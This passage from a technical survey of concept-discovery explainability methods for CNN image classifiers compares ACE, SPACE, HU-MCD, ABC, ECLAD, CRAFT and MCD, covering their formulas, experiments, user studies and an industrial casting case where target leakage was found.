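Cutting along a superpixel's border can also damage the edge that the classifier uses. SLIC puts borders where the colour changes. A crack in concrete is a dark line with lighter material on both sides, so SLIC may isolate the line or divide it between neighbouring segments. The padding then replaces the adjoining concrete with grey, which removes the contrast that made the line a crack. Any cut-out also loses its wider surroundings. A dark disc may be a pinhole on one part of a casting and a drilled hole on another, and the patch alone may not show which.

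### SPACE: square slices at the original size

SPACE, which Posada-Moreno and colleagues designed for quality control, keeps ACE's general plan but changes how it makes, selects and compares patches.

SPACE first slices each image of the class into a grid of $n_s \times n_s$ equal squares. The grid lines ignore the content of the picture, so they do not systematically follow its edges. SPACE then computes a Grad-CAM saliency map $S_j$ for image $j$ and gives every patch $o$ a score:

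$$\psi_{j,o} = \frac{1}{|A_{j,o}|} \sum_{q \in A_{j,o}} S_j(q)$$

Here $A_{j,o}$ is the set of pixels in the patch whose saliency is above zero, $|A_{j,o}|$ is their number, and $S_j(q)$ is the saliency of pixel $q$. The score is therefore the average saliency of the pixels in $A_{j,o}$. A patch with ten pixels at 0.9 and the rest at zero scores higher than one with 500 pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero, although its total saliency is only 9, compared with 250. Posada-Moreno and colleagues intend this preference for a few important pixels over many moderate ones, and they argue that it makes the selection less sensitive to noisy maps and to patch size. One stray pixel with high saliency could put an irrelevant patch first, though Grad-CAM maps are smooth enough that this should be rare.

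In the experiments, SPACE kept the top 10% of patches from each image, which is three or four patches on a 6 by 6 grid. This removes uninformative background before clustering but, as with VRX, prevents any pattern that Grad-CAM misses from becoming a concept.

SPACE then tiles each patch $n_s$ times across and $n_s$ times down to fill the input. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue from the receptive field that a tile larger than the region needed to encode a feature should produce activations like those of the original photograph. This seems reasonable for early and middle layers. Near the output, the network combines information from the whole picture, so 64 copies of a pinhole may not have the same effect as one.

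Tiling also creates seams where the right edge of the patch touches its own left edge. An 8 by 8 tiling has fourteen seams. Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that seams rarely define a class in quality control, and that training with random crops or mixed images can make a network less sensitive to them. They advise against using SPACE on datasets that contain features similar to the seams. Concrete comes close to this exception, because a straight jump in brightness looks a little like a crack.

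SPACE flattens the activations of each tiled image and reduces them to 30 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. It then clusters the results with OPTICS, which groups points that lie densely together, using the Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences in each number). The k-means algorithm in ACE needs the number of clusters in advance, assigns every point to a cluster and works best when clusters are round and similar in size. OPTICS does not need the number in advance, allows irregular shapes and can leave isolated points out.

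SPACE's last change is to the random images that TCAV needs. According to Posada-Moreno and colleagues, ACE compares its enlarged segments with complete photographs. A linear classifier can separate these two sets by blur or grey padding alone, so the CAV may represent the editing instead of the concept. SPACE takes random crops from images of the other classes and tiles them in the same way, so both sets contain seams. The t-test then compares each concept's TCAV scores with scores from pairs of random sets.

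### Results on concrete, metal nuts and leather

Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained three CNNs (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) on each of three public datasets, with ten random seeds per combination. They ran ACE and SPACE on every network and judged from each concept's example images whether it was "aligned", meaning that it showed the feature that defines the class. The table gives the average share of aligned concepts. ACE used its usual three levels of segmentation, and SPACE used grids from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8 for the concrete dataset and from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 for the other two.

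| Dataset and class | Network | ACE | SPACE, range over grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, cracked | DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.94–1.00 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.86–0.89 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Metal nuts, colour marks | DenseNet-121 | 0.36 | 0.43–1.00 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.70–1.00 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.57–1.00 |
| Leather, red marks | DenseNet-121 | 0.09 | 0.53–1.00 |
| | ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.13–0.45 |
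| | VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.38–0.58 |

SPACE did better than ACE in every row, but its results were not always good. On leather, most of its concepts for ResNet-18 missed the red mark, and on concrete with VGG-16 the two methods were close. A method can also get a high share of aligned concepts by returning very few. On nuts with DenseNet-121 and a 5 by 5 grid, SPACE returned one concept per run, and it was aligned. ACE returned about ten, of which nearly four were aligned. An engineer with little time would probably prefer SPACE's list, but one who wanted to know everything the network used might not.

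The judging also has a weakness, because the researchers did it themselves and would have been able to tell from the shape of the patches which method had produced each concept. They reply that cracks are obvious to anyone and that the nuts came with masks marking the defects. That is fair for these datasets but would not hold for subtler defects.

The concrete dataset has 20,000 photographs of sound concrete and 20,000 of cracked concrete, and the VGG-16 network classified 99.9% of the test images correctly. In two example runs, with 70-pixel and 35-pixel patches, SPACE returned a single concept, which showed cracks and had a TCAV score of 1.0. Three ACE runs mostly produced concepts of normal concrete, and only about 20% of the concepts showed cracks. More than 48% of ACE's concepts scored 0, most of those with cracks scored close to 0, and the best scored 0.61. When ACE divided each image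 into 200 segments, its top concepts contained no cracks.

These figures need some caution. The single concept was not typical. Over ten seeds, the same type of network and the same 6 by 6 grid gave 11 concepts on average, about ten of which showed cracks. The scores also come from the dense layer before the softmax (the step that turns logits into probabilities). If only a linear step separates that layer from the logit, the gradient is the same for every image, so each CAV scores exactly 0 or 1 and the average is just the share of CAVs that point towards the class. With only two classes, SPACE's "random" crops also all come from sound concrete. A CAV that separates cracked tiles from sound ones points in almost the same direction as the class, so a score of 1.0 is close to what one would expect.

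The scores still fail to reflect the network's dependence on cracks, even though ACE's concepts include cracks. Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame the segmentation, padding and interpolation. But SPACE differs from ACE in its segments, selection, resizing, clustering and random sets, so comparing the two methods cannot separate the effects of these changes. The change of scale may account for much of the difference or only a little.

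The metal nut photographs show a nut on a black background. The researchers explained the class of nuts with red, blue or black marks, which has only 22 images, compared with 242 of sound nuts. On a 7 by 7 grid, SPACE found three concepts, all significant and important, and the top two showed the marks. On a 14 by 14 grid it found 18, including some patches of dark metal that might indicate a bias. ACE's results depended on the number of segments. It found red marks with 15 or 200 segments but none with 50, so an analyst who chose 50 might have concluded that the network did not use the marks.

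SPACE depends on a similar choice of patch size, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues warn that its patches must not be smaller than the features of interest. In the table's averages, the finest grid gave the lowest share of aligned concepts for the nuts in two of the three networks. A single grid cannot suit a dataset where both long scratches and pinholes matter.

### The castings and the two moulds

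The last case came from an industrial partner, Deevio. Posada-Moreno and colleagues had 139 photographs of sound castings and 141 of defective ones, most with pinholes, and a network that classified every test image correctly. SPACE returned seven concepts on a 9 by 9 grid and eight on an 18 by 18 grid. One concept in each run was not significant, and the others scored between 0.71 and 1.0. Pinholes were among the top two concepts in both runs. Other high-scoring concepts showed a yellow line along an edge of the part and letters on its back, neither of which is a defect.

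A domain expert explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with slightly different shapes and letters. This is target leakage, which means the training data contain a clue to the label that will be missing or wrong in use. If the factory cast a faulty part in the "good" mould, the line and letters would count as evidence that it is sound. The perfect test accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the test images presumably came from the same two moulds.

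ACE also found the yellow lines, inside large segments, so it could have given part of the warning. But none of its concepts specifically showed pinholes, which gave the false impression that the network relied only on the lines. Posada-Moreno and colleagues attribute this to the heavy interpolation of small segments and the vagueness of large ones.

The expert's account confirms that the clue was in the data, but it doesn't by itself show that the network used it. The researchers report no test in which they painted over the line or the letters. They write that finding the leak made it possible to correct, but they give no results for a corrected classifier. Still, SPACE had pointed to these regions before the expert explained them, and a method that raised the right suspicion from 280 photographs would be worth running before any such network went into service.

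The castings also reveal a flaw in the alignment measure. It counts the yellow line as an error because the line does not show the defect that defines the class, yet the line was the most useful thing SPACE found. A method that hid every unexpected concept would reach 100% alignment but would have concealed the leak. The share of aligned concepts therefore depends on the quality of the classifier and the data as well as the method, and it is a reasonable score only when the network has little besides the defect to use, as with concrete.

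### Masking inside the network and cropping by activation

Two later methods keep the region at its original size without tiling it. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues introduced HU-MCD in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025). It builds on MCD, which represents each concept by several directions in the network's activations instead of one. HU-MCD takes its regions from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines objects and their parts. It uses the finest set of outlines for each image and drops any region that covers less than 1% of the image.

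HU-MCD leaves each region where it is and hides the rest of the image inside the network. The technique, layer masking, comes from Balasubramanian and Feizi. A mask $m$, with 1 for visible locations and 0 for hidden ones, travels through the network together with the activation map $x$. For a layer $g$ with filters of width $k$, the masked version is

$$g_m(x, m) = \big(g(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x, m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

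$\mathrm{Pad}_k$ fills the hidden cells next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeats this until the filling is as wide as the filter. Without this padding, if a row of visible numbers 5, 6, 6 is followed by hidden cells set to zero, a filter that subtracts each number from the next gives −6 at the border, a strong edge that is not in the photograph. If the hidden cells hold copies of the 6, the filter gives 0. $\mathrm{MaxPool}_k$ then marks as visible every output location whose filter touched at least one visible cell, and the next layer ignores the others. The final averaging step divides by the visible share of the map, so that a region's small size does not by itself weaken the signal.

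With this technique, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet when up to half of each image's 16-by-16 squares were removed at random. When Balasubramanian and Feizi removed SLIC superpixels at random, accuracy averaged over all amounts of removal was 54% with layer masking, 42% with grey fill and 35% with black fill.

SAM's outlines created a new difficulty because they follow the edges of objects so closely that the padding would erase the shape. A tyre surrounded by copies of its own rubber, for example, is only a dark area. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore leave the first layer unmasked. In ResNet-50 its filters are 7 pixels wide, so they include about three pixels of the real surroundings on each side. When a region covers more than a quarter of the image, HU-MCD shrinks it by the width of the filter, because a background region might otherwise reveal the outline of the object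 removed from it. They describe this approach as pragmatic and "not flawless". It lets back in some of the outline information that layer masking was meant to hide, at least for small regions.

*Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) proposes Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), a method that uses the classifier's activations to choose regions. For each image, ABC groups channels of the last convolutional layer that are active in the same places and averages each group, producing three to eight summary maps. It then runs SLIC on these maps instead of on the photograph, at three levels of detail. From each map, it keeps the segment that best covers the most active 5% of the area while including little inactive area, and cuts that segment's bounding box out of the photograph.

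The crop is a rectangle, so it needs no padding, and ABC does not resize it. The network's filters slide over the image and can handle any size. Only the fully connected layers at the end need a fixed size, and ABC leaves those out. It averages the activations over the crop instead, which gives vectors of equal length for crops of different sizes. It then uses a matrix factorisation to find concept vectors, discards incoherent concepts and merges near-duplicates. For "volcano", it merged two concepts that both showed clouds and smoke. Bianchi and colleagues set the thresholds for discarding and merging by hand.

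The table compares the methods on the distortions described above.

| Method | Region | Scale | Border of the region | Surroundings | New side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | SLIC superpixel | Changed | Grey padding, edges often lost | Lost | – |
| SPACE | Grid square | Kept | No padding | Lost outside the square | Seams and repeated copies |
| HU-MCD | SAM outline | Kept | About three real pixels, then masking | Lost beyond those pixels | Outline of small regions may show |
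| ABC | Box around an active area | Kept | No padding | Lost outside the box | Artificial border around small crops |

None of the proposed repairs restores a patch's surroundings, and a method that explains images through separate regions probably cannot. The side effect listed for ABC arises because most CNNs surround their input with zeros so that filters can reach the edge. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid, so a 28-pixel crop would leave a single location whose receptive field consists mostly of those zeros. The effect would be smaller for larger crops.

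HU-MCD also drops regions smaller than 1% of the image, which matters for inspection. In a 224×224 image, that limit is about 500 pixels. A round hole 7 pixels wide covers about 38, so HU-MCD would drop the hole before the network processed it.

### What people recognised and what removal showed

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on ten ImageNet classes, using ResNet-50. They showed 41 participants photographs with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class it matched. Participants could choose up to three concepts or none. They were right 70.24% of the time for HU-MCD, 42.93% for ACE and 31.22% for MCD, where guessing would give 20%. They also called 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, against 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD. Each participant answered only five questions per method, but the differences are large.

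ACE's 43% is far below the 99% that Ghorbani and colleagues obtained with their intruder test, but the new task was harder because the wrong answers were other concepts from the same class rather than obviously unrelated ones. It is also closer to how an analyst has to use an explanation, which is to decide which concept a region in a new photograph belongs to.

Bianchi and colleagues ran a similar matching game to compare ABC with CRAFT, which crops square patches and factorises their activations. The 216 participants chose among three groups of images. They scored 94.91% on ABC's concepts and 69.33% on CRAFT's, and experience with machine learning made no significant difference. Part of the gap arose because ABC merges similar concepts, whereas CRAFT returned a default of ten per class, some of them overlapping, which made the right group harder to pick. The 94.91% and the 70.24% aren't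 comparable, since the number of options and the classes differed.

Both studies measure how readable the concepts are, which favours HU-MCD because SAM outlines objects and their parts, the sort of thing people recognise. HU-MCD may miss other patterns as a result. *ConceptScope* (2025), which proposes a rival method based on sparse autoencoders, argues that HU-MCD finds coarse concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky" but struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. This criticism comes from a competitor, but it fits the design because an outline around an object does not isolate its texture. HU-MCD can still reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant features when those features have an outline. For the class "tailed frog", it returned human hands as a concept.

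To test whether the classifier uses the concepts, both groups removed them from images in order of importance. Grobrügge and colleagues did this on 500 validation images and also ran the reverse test, adding concepts to a blank image. Accuracy changed more sharply with HU-MCD's concepts than with those of ACE or MCD in both tests, but when concepts were added, MCD did nearly as well as HU-MCD and ACE was close to random. ACE was at a disadvantage because it ranked concepts by one TCAV score for the whole class, while HU-MCD ranked them separately for each image.

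Removal tests on CNNs have the same problem as grey padding. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which scores the regions of an image by blanking them out. When they removed the regions that LIME rated highest, ResNet-50 changed its predictions about as often as when they removed random regions. The blanks themselves seem to have caused most of the changes. On a vision transformer, where they could drop regions completely, removing LIME's top regions changed predictions clearly more often than removing random ones.

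Bianchi and colleagues set pixels to zero on 5,000 images from ten classes and recorded the drop in the class logit. Each concept's mask covered the most active 5% of its map. Removing the concepts one after another gave similar curves for ABC and CRAFT. However, five non-overlapping masks would blank out a quarter of the image, the level at which Jain and colleagues found ResNet-50's predictions largely irrelevant. Removing each concept separately avoids most of this problem. In that test, ABC's top-ranked concept lowered the logit more than CRAFT's did, and for both methods the drops from later concepts followed their ranking.

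## Finding concepts in activation maps instead of isolated patches

ACE, SPACE and HU-MCD all select regions of a photograph and run the classifier on each region separately. This causes most of the distortions, and it may not be necessary. When a CNN processes a whole photograph, its activation map already holds one vector for each location. A method can collect these vectors from many photographs and group them directly, so the classifier processes only ordinary photographs, without grey padding, enlargement or seams. It also processes each photograph once, whereas ACE may need 145 passes per photograph. Because each vector has a position, the method can also show where in the photograph a concept lies.

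An engineer who cannot see where the important concept lies in an image may misdiagnose a CNN's error. Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe a casting with darker edges than usual and a shiny patch elsewhere. If a CNN wrongly classifies this casting as defective because of the shiny patch, the engineer may blame the edges.

### ECLAD: a descriptor for every pixel

ECLAD stands for Extracting Concepts with Local Aggregated Descriptors. It starts by choosing several layers $l_1, \dots, l_n$ of the trained network. For each image $x$, it enlarges the activation map of every chosen layer to the size of the image, using bilinear interpolation, and stacks the enlarged maps:

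$$d_x = \left[f_U(f_{l_1}(x)) \;\cdots\; f_U(f_{l_n}(x))\right]$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation map at layer $l$ and $f_U$ is the enlargement. The vector $d_{x,(a,b)}$ at pixel $(a,b)$ is that pixel's local aggregated descriptor. It combines information about edges and colours from early layers with information about parts and objects from later layers.

These descriptors are large. The four main blocks of ResNet-50 end in 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so using all four would give 3,840 numbers per pixel, or about 193 million for a 224 × 224 image. ECLAD therefore uses minibatch k-means, which updates the cluster centres on one small batch of images at a time, discarding each batch after use. Each final centre $\gamma_j$ is the concept vector of concept $j$.

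To find concept $j$ in an image, ECLAD gives every pixel to its nearest centre:

$$m^{j}_{x,(a,b)} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \arg\min_q \lVert d_{x,(a,b)} - \gamma_q\rVert = j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The mask $m^j_x$ shows where the concept lies. To illustrate a concept, ECLAD darkens everything outside the mask. ECLAD clusters the images of all classes together, so white fur on a wolf and on a Samoyed can form one concept, whereas ACE would find it twice.

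The importance score starts from single pixels too. ECLAD computes the gradient of class $k$'s score with respect to each chosen activation map, then enlarges and stacks these gradients in the same way to get a vector $g_{x,(a,b)}$ for every pixel. The pixel's sensitivity is

$$s^k_{x,(a,b)} = g_{x,(a,b)}^{\top}\, d_{x,(a,b)}$$

TCAV multiplies the gradient by a CAV and keeps only the sign of the result, whereas ECLAD multiplies the gradient by the activation itself and keeps the size. This roughly estimates how much the score would drop if the activation at that pixel fell to zero.

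ECLAD next averages the sensitivities of all pixels that belong to concept $j$, once over the images of class $k$ (the set $E_k$) and once over all other images in the dataset $E$. The difference is the contrastive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{CS}^k_j = \overline{S_j^{k,E_k}} - \overline{S_j^{k,E\setminus E_k}}$$

Suppose that pinholes have an average sensitivity of 0.6 towards "defective" in pictures of defective castings and 0.1 in pictures of sound ones. Their contrastive sensitivity is 0.5. Plain metal with an average of 0.2 in both groups gets 0, because it raises the score for "defective" equally everywhere and so cannot help to tell the classes apart. Finally, ECLAD takes each concept's largest contrast over all classes, positive or negative, and divides it by the largest contrast of any concept:

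$$\mathrm{RI}_j = \frac{\mathrm{CS}^{k_j}_j}{\max_{q,k}\lvert \mathrm{CS}^k_q\rvert}, \qquad k_j = \arg\max_k \lvert \mathrm{CS}^k_j\rvert$$

This relative importance lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that the concept counts against the class $k_j$.

The score ignores area because it averages over pixels. A pinhole of 38 pixels with a sensitivity of 0.5 would outrank a stained region of 5,000 pixels with a sensitivity of 0.1, although their total sensitivities are 19 and 500. An inspector looking for small defects may want that ranking, but it doesn't show which concept adds more to the class score. Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested the score on synthetic pictures of characters, where they knew which shapes were decisive.

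*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (2023) reuses these per-pixel descriptors for industrial images because they keep the positions that are lost when an activation map is flattened. The resulting masks can explain both a single decision and the classifier's general behaviour.

A vector in an activation map also encodes some of its surroundings, which an isolated patch loses. This helps when context distinguishes similar patterns, such as pinholes and drilled holes in castings. But it also makes the concept less precise, since a vector over defect-free metal may reflect the pinhole next to it. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), a method that traces connections between concepts in successive layers, returns to patches to remove this context. It finds segments inside the network, sets everything outside them to zero, enlarges them and runs them through the network again. The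 choice between patches and activation maps therefore depends partly on whether the analyst counts a pattern's surroundings as part of the concept.

Another approach groups channels instead of locations. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) records where in each image every channel responds most strongly. With 100 images, each channel has 200 coordinates, and k-means groups channels whose peaks fall in nearly the same places across the images. The groups reflect position more than appearance, so the method could merge the eye and the beak of a small bird.

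### Activations as weighted sums of concepts

With k-means, every location belongs to exactly one concept. A location at the edge of a wheel may contain rubber and metal, however, and its vector probably reflects both. Matrix factorisation allows for such mixtures. It arranges $n$ activation vectors of length $p$ as the rows of a matrix $A$ and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

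$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

The $r$ columns of $W$ are the concept vectors, which form the dictionary. Each row of $U$ holds the weights for combining these concepts to approximate one activation.

A toy layer with three channels might have two concepts, "rubber" = (1, 0, 1) and "metal" = (0, 1, 1). A location with weights (2, 1) then has the activation 2×(1, 0, 1) + 1×(0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3). Setting the rubber weight to zero leaves (0, 1, 1). K-means with the same two vectors as centres would assign the location only to rubber, which is at a distance of 2.4 against 2.8 for metal, and so would miss the metal.

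Now let the rest of the network be a linear classifier whose weights for the class "van" are (1, 0, 0.5). The logit is 2×1 + 1×0 + 3×0.5 = 3.5, and without rubber it falls to 0.5. Rubber therefore contributes 3 and metal 0.5. This calculation blanks out no pixels, so it avoids the crossword-like images that mislead CNNs in ordinary removal tests. A less obvious risk is that no real photograph may ever produce the edited activation, and later layers could respond to it oddly.

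Several familiar techniques have this form and differ in their constraints. K-means assigns each activation to one concept with a weight of 1. PCA requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular and allows negative weights, which can be hard to interpret because it is unclear what −2 units of rubber would look like. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers, so it builds activations only by adding concepts. Sparse autoencoders also have this form, and learn a larger dictionary with few active weights at a time.

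### CRAFT: factorising the activations of crops

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to one class at a time. It uses the images that the classifier assigns to the class, whatever their true labels, because leaving out the misclassified ones could hide a bias. It takes random rectangular crops from these images and resizes them to the network's input size, which avoids grey padding but still changes the scale of the image content.

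Fel and colleagues justify the resizing by pointing out that modern classifiers train on image crops. This is reasonable for ImageNet networks, but less reassuring for an inspection network trained only on images of parts taken at one distance, because an enlarged pinhole is still unlike its training images.

The network processes every crop, and CRAFT averages the resulting activation map into a single vector. This makes CRAFT something of a hybrid, because it still encodes patches and needs a pass for each one. Its novelty lies in what it does with the vectors. With the crops' activations as the rows of $A$, it solves

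$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\, W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This works only if the activations are never negative, which holds for the many networks that set negative values to zero. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments. For "chain saw" they included the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

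To analyse a new image, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the non-negative weights that best reproduce the image's activation. An ordinary saliency method can then trace a concept's weight back to the pixels. Because an iterative solver computes the weights, CRAFT uses implicit differentiation to get their derivatives without differentiating through each of the solver's steps. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt, which often appears in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow. These concepts plausibly explain the mistake, although "ski pants" is only the researchers' name for a group of crops.

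**Sub-concepts.** A late layer may merge patterns that a person would separate, because the network has to give every variety of a class a high score for that class. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT selects the 10% of crops with the highest weight for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. The analyst can repeat this to build a hierarchy of concepts.

**Ranking.** CRAFT ranks its concepts by total Sobol indices, a measure from sensitivity analysis. It draws a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 for every concept, multiplies the concept's weight by it, passes the altered activation through the rest of the network $h$ and records the output $Y = h((U \odot M)W^{\top})$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. After many draws, the index for concept $i$ is

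$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every concept except $i$ is held fixed ($M_{\sim i}$ stands for the numbers of all the other concepts). The index includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others, which TCAV can miss because it takes only a tiny step in one direction.

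In the toy layer, $Y = 3M_1 + 0.5M_2$, so rubber has an index of 9/9.25 ≈ 0.97 and metal about 0.03. Rubber supplies only 86% of the logit, but variance grows with the square of a contribution, so the index exaggerates the lead of the strongest concept. The index also has no sign, so metal would have the same index if it contributed −0.5, and an analyst would need another calculation to learn that it counted against the class.

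Fel and colleagues compared this ranking with TCAV's by removing concepts from the activations in order of importance, and by rebuilding the activations from the most important concepts alone. In both tests, run on more than 100,000 images, the network's output changed faster with the Sobol ranking. The comparison was fair because both rankings used the same concepts, but it covers only the part of the activation that the 25 concepts reproduce.

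### Do CRAFT's concepts help people?

Fel and colleagues also measured whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. Participants saw images with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then guessed its predictions for new images without help. The utility score is their accuracy, averaged over three sessions, divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations gave no benefit. One classifier separated huskies from wolves and had a bias that participants were meant to find. Another sorted photographs of leaves from fossil studies, a task too hard for untrained people. The third confused red foxes with kit foxes in ways that were difficult to understand.

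| Explanation shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Red and kit foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped most with the biased classifier. After one session, people who used it predicted 90.6% of the classifier's decisions correctly, compared with 55.7% for people without explanations. On the leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than a plain saliency map. On the foxes, people who saw its explanations did worse than people who saw none, and no other method beat that baseline. The evidence therefore supports using such concepts to find a bias that appears as a recognisable thing in the image, but not to understand fine distinctions between similar classes.

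ACE scored below CRAFT throughout, even when CRAFT showed concepts without maps. The two methods differ in their regions, grouping and ranking, so the experiment doesn't show which difference helped CRAFT.

A separate study with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople tested the sub-concepts. Participants saw five crops from one class and picked the one that came from a different concept, where guessing would give 20%. Experts succeeded 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be chance ($p = 0.18$). Laypeople succeeded 61.1% and 67.0% of the time ($p = 0.043$). Participants then saw a crop and chose whether it fit better with its concept or its sub-concept, and both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. Some preference for the sub-concept is expected, because a smaller, more selective group usually looks more like any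 one of its members.

Fel and colleagues list other limitations. Solving NMF exactly is impractical, and their approximation may give different dictionaries on different runs, though they saw little variation. The method also needs enough images of the class. The 22 photographs of colour-marked nuts in the SPACE experiments might be too few, and taking many crops from each would add little variety.

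### MCD: concepts with several dimensions

A dictionary element is a single direction, but a pattern such as "fur" varies in colour, length and lighting, and one direction may not capture all of this variation. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) therefore defines a concept as a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of several directions. A subspace with two directions is a plane through the origin.

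MCD uses sparse subspace clustering to group the vectors from the last hidden layer. This algorithm approximates each vector as a combination of a few others and groups vectors that help reconstruct one another, even if they lie far apart. PCA then finds a small set of directions for each cluster. The directions that no concept covers form a remainder, the orthogonal complement.

Every activation vector $\phi$ now splits in exactly one way into a part $\phi^l$ for each of the $n_c$ concepts, plus the remainder. In many CNNs, only averaging and a linear classifier come after the last hidden layer. If $w$ is the classifier's weight vector for a class and $b$ is a constant, the logit is

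$$\phi \cdot w + b = \sum_{l=1}^{n_c+1} \phi^l \cdot w + b$$

This is the completeness relation. Each term is one concept's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. In the toy layer they are 3 for rubber, 0.5 for metal and 0 for the remainder. Calculating the same products before averaging gives a map of where in the image each concept raises or lowers the score.

The remainder could still do much of the work. MCD measures this with a completeness score, the share of the classifier's weight vector that the concepts cover:

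$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lvert w^{\perp}\rvert^2}{\lvert w\rvert^2}$$

Here $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ in the remainder. For the van classifier, $\lvert w\rvert^2$ is 1.25 and $\lvert w^{\perp}\rvert^2$ is about 0.083, so the two concepts have a completeness score of about 0.93.

Completeness holds for any division of the space, so even an arbitrary set of subspaces would produce contributions that add up exactly. It therefore doesn't show that each contribution corresponds to a pattern that the network treats as a unit. The exact version also works only at the last hidden layer, since earlier layers would need a linear approximation of everything after them.

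The experiments used ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 trained with an improved procedure. To reach a completeness score of 0.5, MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average, while PCA, which the earlier method ICE uses to find single directions in activation maps, needed 146.7. MCD therefore gives a person about a thirtieth as many concepts to look at. But each MCD concept has 44 directions, which makes about 210 in total, so PCA covered the same share of the weights with fewer directions. Whether five broad concepts are easier to understand than 147 narrow ones depends on whether people can grasp what the 44 directions in each broad concept have in common. The MCD experiments did not test this on people, and participants in a later study by Grobrügge and colleagues often failed to recognise MCD's concepts.

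In a test that removed concept regions from images, accuracy fell faster with MCD's own clusters than with k-means or ACE. MCD filled the removed regions from their surroundings instead of with grey, to keep the images realistic. With PCA, and with a version of MCD that forced its subspaces to be perpendicular, only the first removal affected accuracy, because one concept covered the whole object. In a picture of a golden retriever, the perpendicular versions failed to separate the head from the fur. Related patterns in a network need not be perpendicular, so a method that requires them to be may impose its own structure.

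Fel and colleagues instead object that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as two concepts. This is puzzling if ICE uses a separate vector for each location, as the MCD paper describes, because position should then matter only if the network itself encodes grass differently in the two places.

MCD also gave different results for two ResNet-50s with different training. For "beach wagon", five concepts covered 89% of the weights in the network with the original training and 49% in the one with improved training. The original network's five concepts were roughly car body, windows, roof, wheels and street. The newer network was somewhat more accurate on the ten classes (84% against 80%).

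### Clusters that can replace the classifier

Boubekki and Clemmensen build explanations for a trained CNN entirely from k-means. They object to superpixels because SLIC computes them without using the network. They also argue that a better importance score cannot fix ACE. CONE-SHAP, a variant of ACE that replaces TCAV with Shapley values (a way of dividing credit among contributors), keeps the same segments and the same unfamiliar crops. They criticize CRAFT because an explanation restricted to a single class leaves parts of the image unexplained. Assigning every location to a cluster avoids these gaps.

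Their framework can explain three parts of a network. The simplest is the classifier's weights. Averaging the vectors $h_r$ of all $R$ locations and then multiplying by the class weights $c_j$ gives the same result as multiplying first and averaging afterwards:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} h_r\Big)\cdot c_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\left(h_r\cdot c_j\right)$$

Each location thus gives its own score, and the weights $c_j$ act as a prototype, a model example with which the network compares every location. The weights are poor examples because they only have to separate the classes, which they can do without lying near any real image. On photographs of 200 bird species, the average cosine similarity between a class's weights and its images was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same direction, compared with 0.93 for a single k-means centre per class.

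The other two options put the k-means prototypes at the network's final output or in a combination of layers. For the combination, Boubekki and Clemmensen enlarge the maps to a common size, as in ECLAD, but divide each layer's vectors by their length and number of channels before stacking them. ECLAD's formula omits this step, so a layer with large values or many channels can dominate its distances. They run k-means separately on the vectors of each class, assign each location in a new image to the nearest prototype, and predict the class whose prototypes have the most locations.

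This produces a prediction to compare with the original network's. The table shows the test accuracy for a ResNet-34, with five prototypes per class for the digits and objects and ten for the birds.

| Classifier | Handwritten digits | Ten kinds of object | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CNN | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Prototypes, last block | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Prototypes, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

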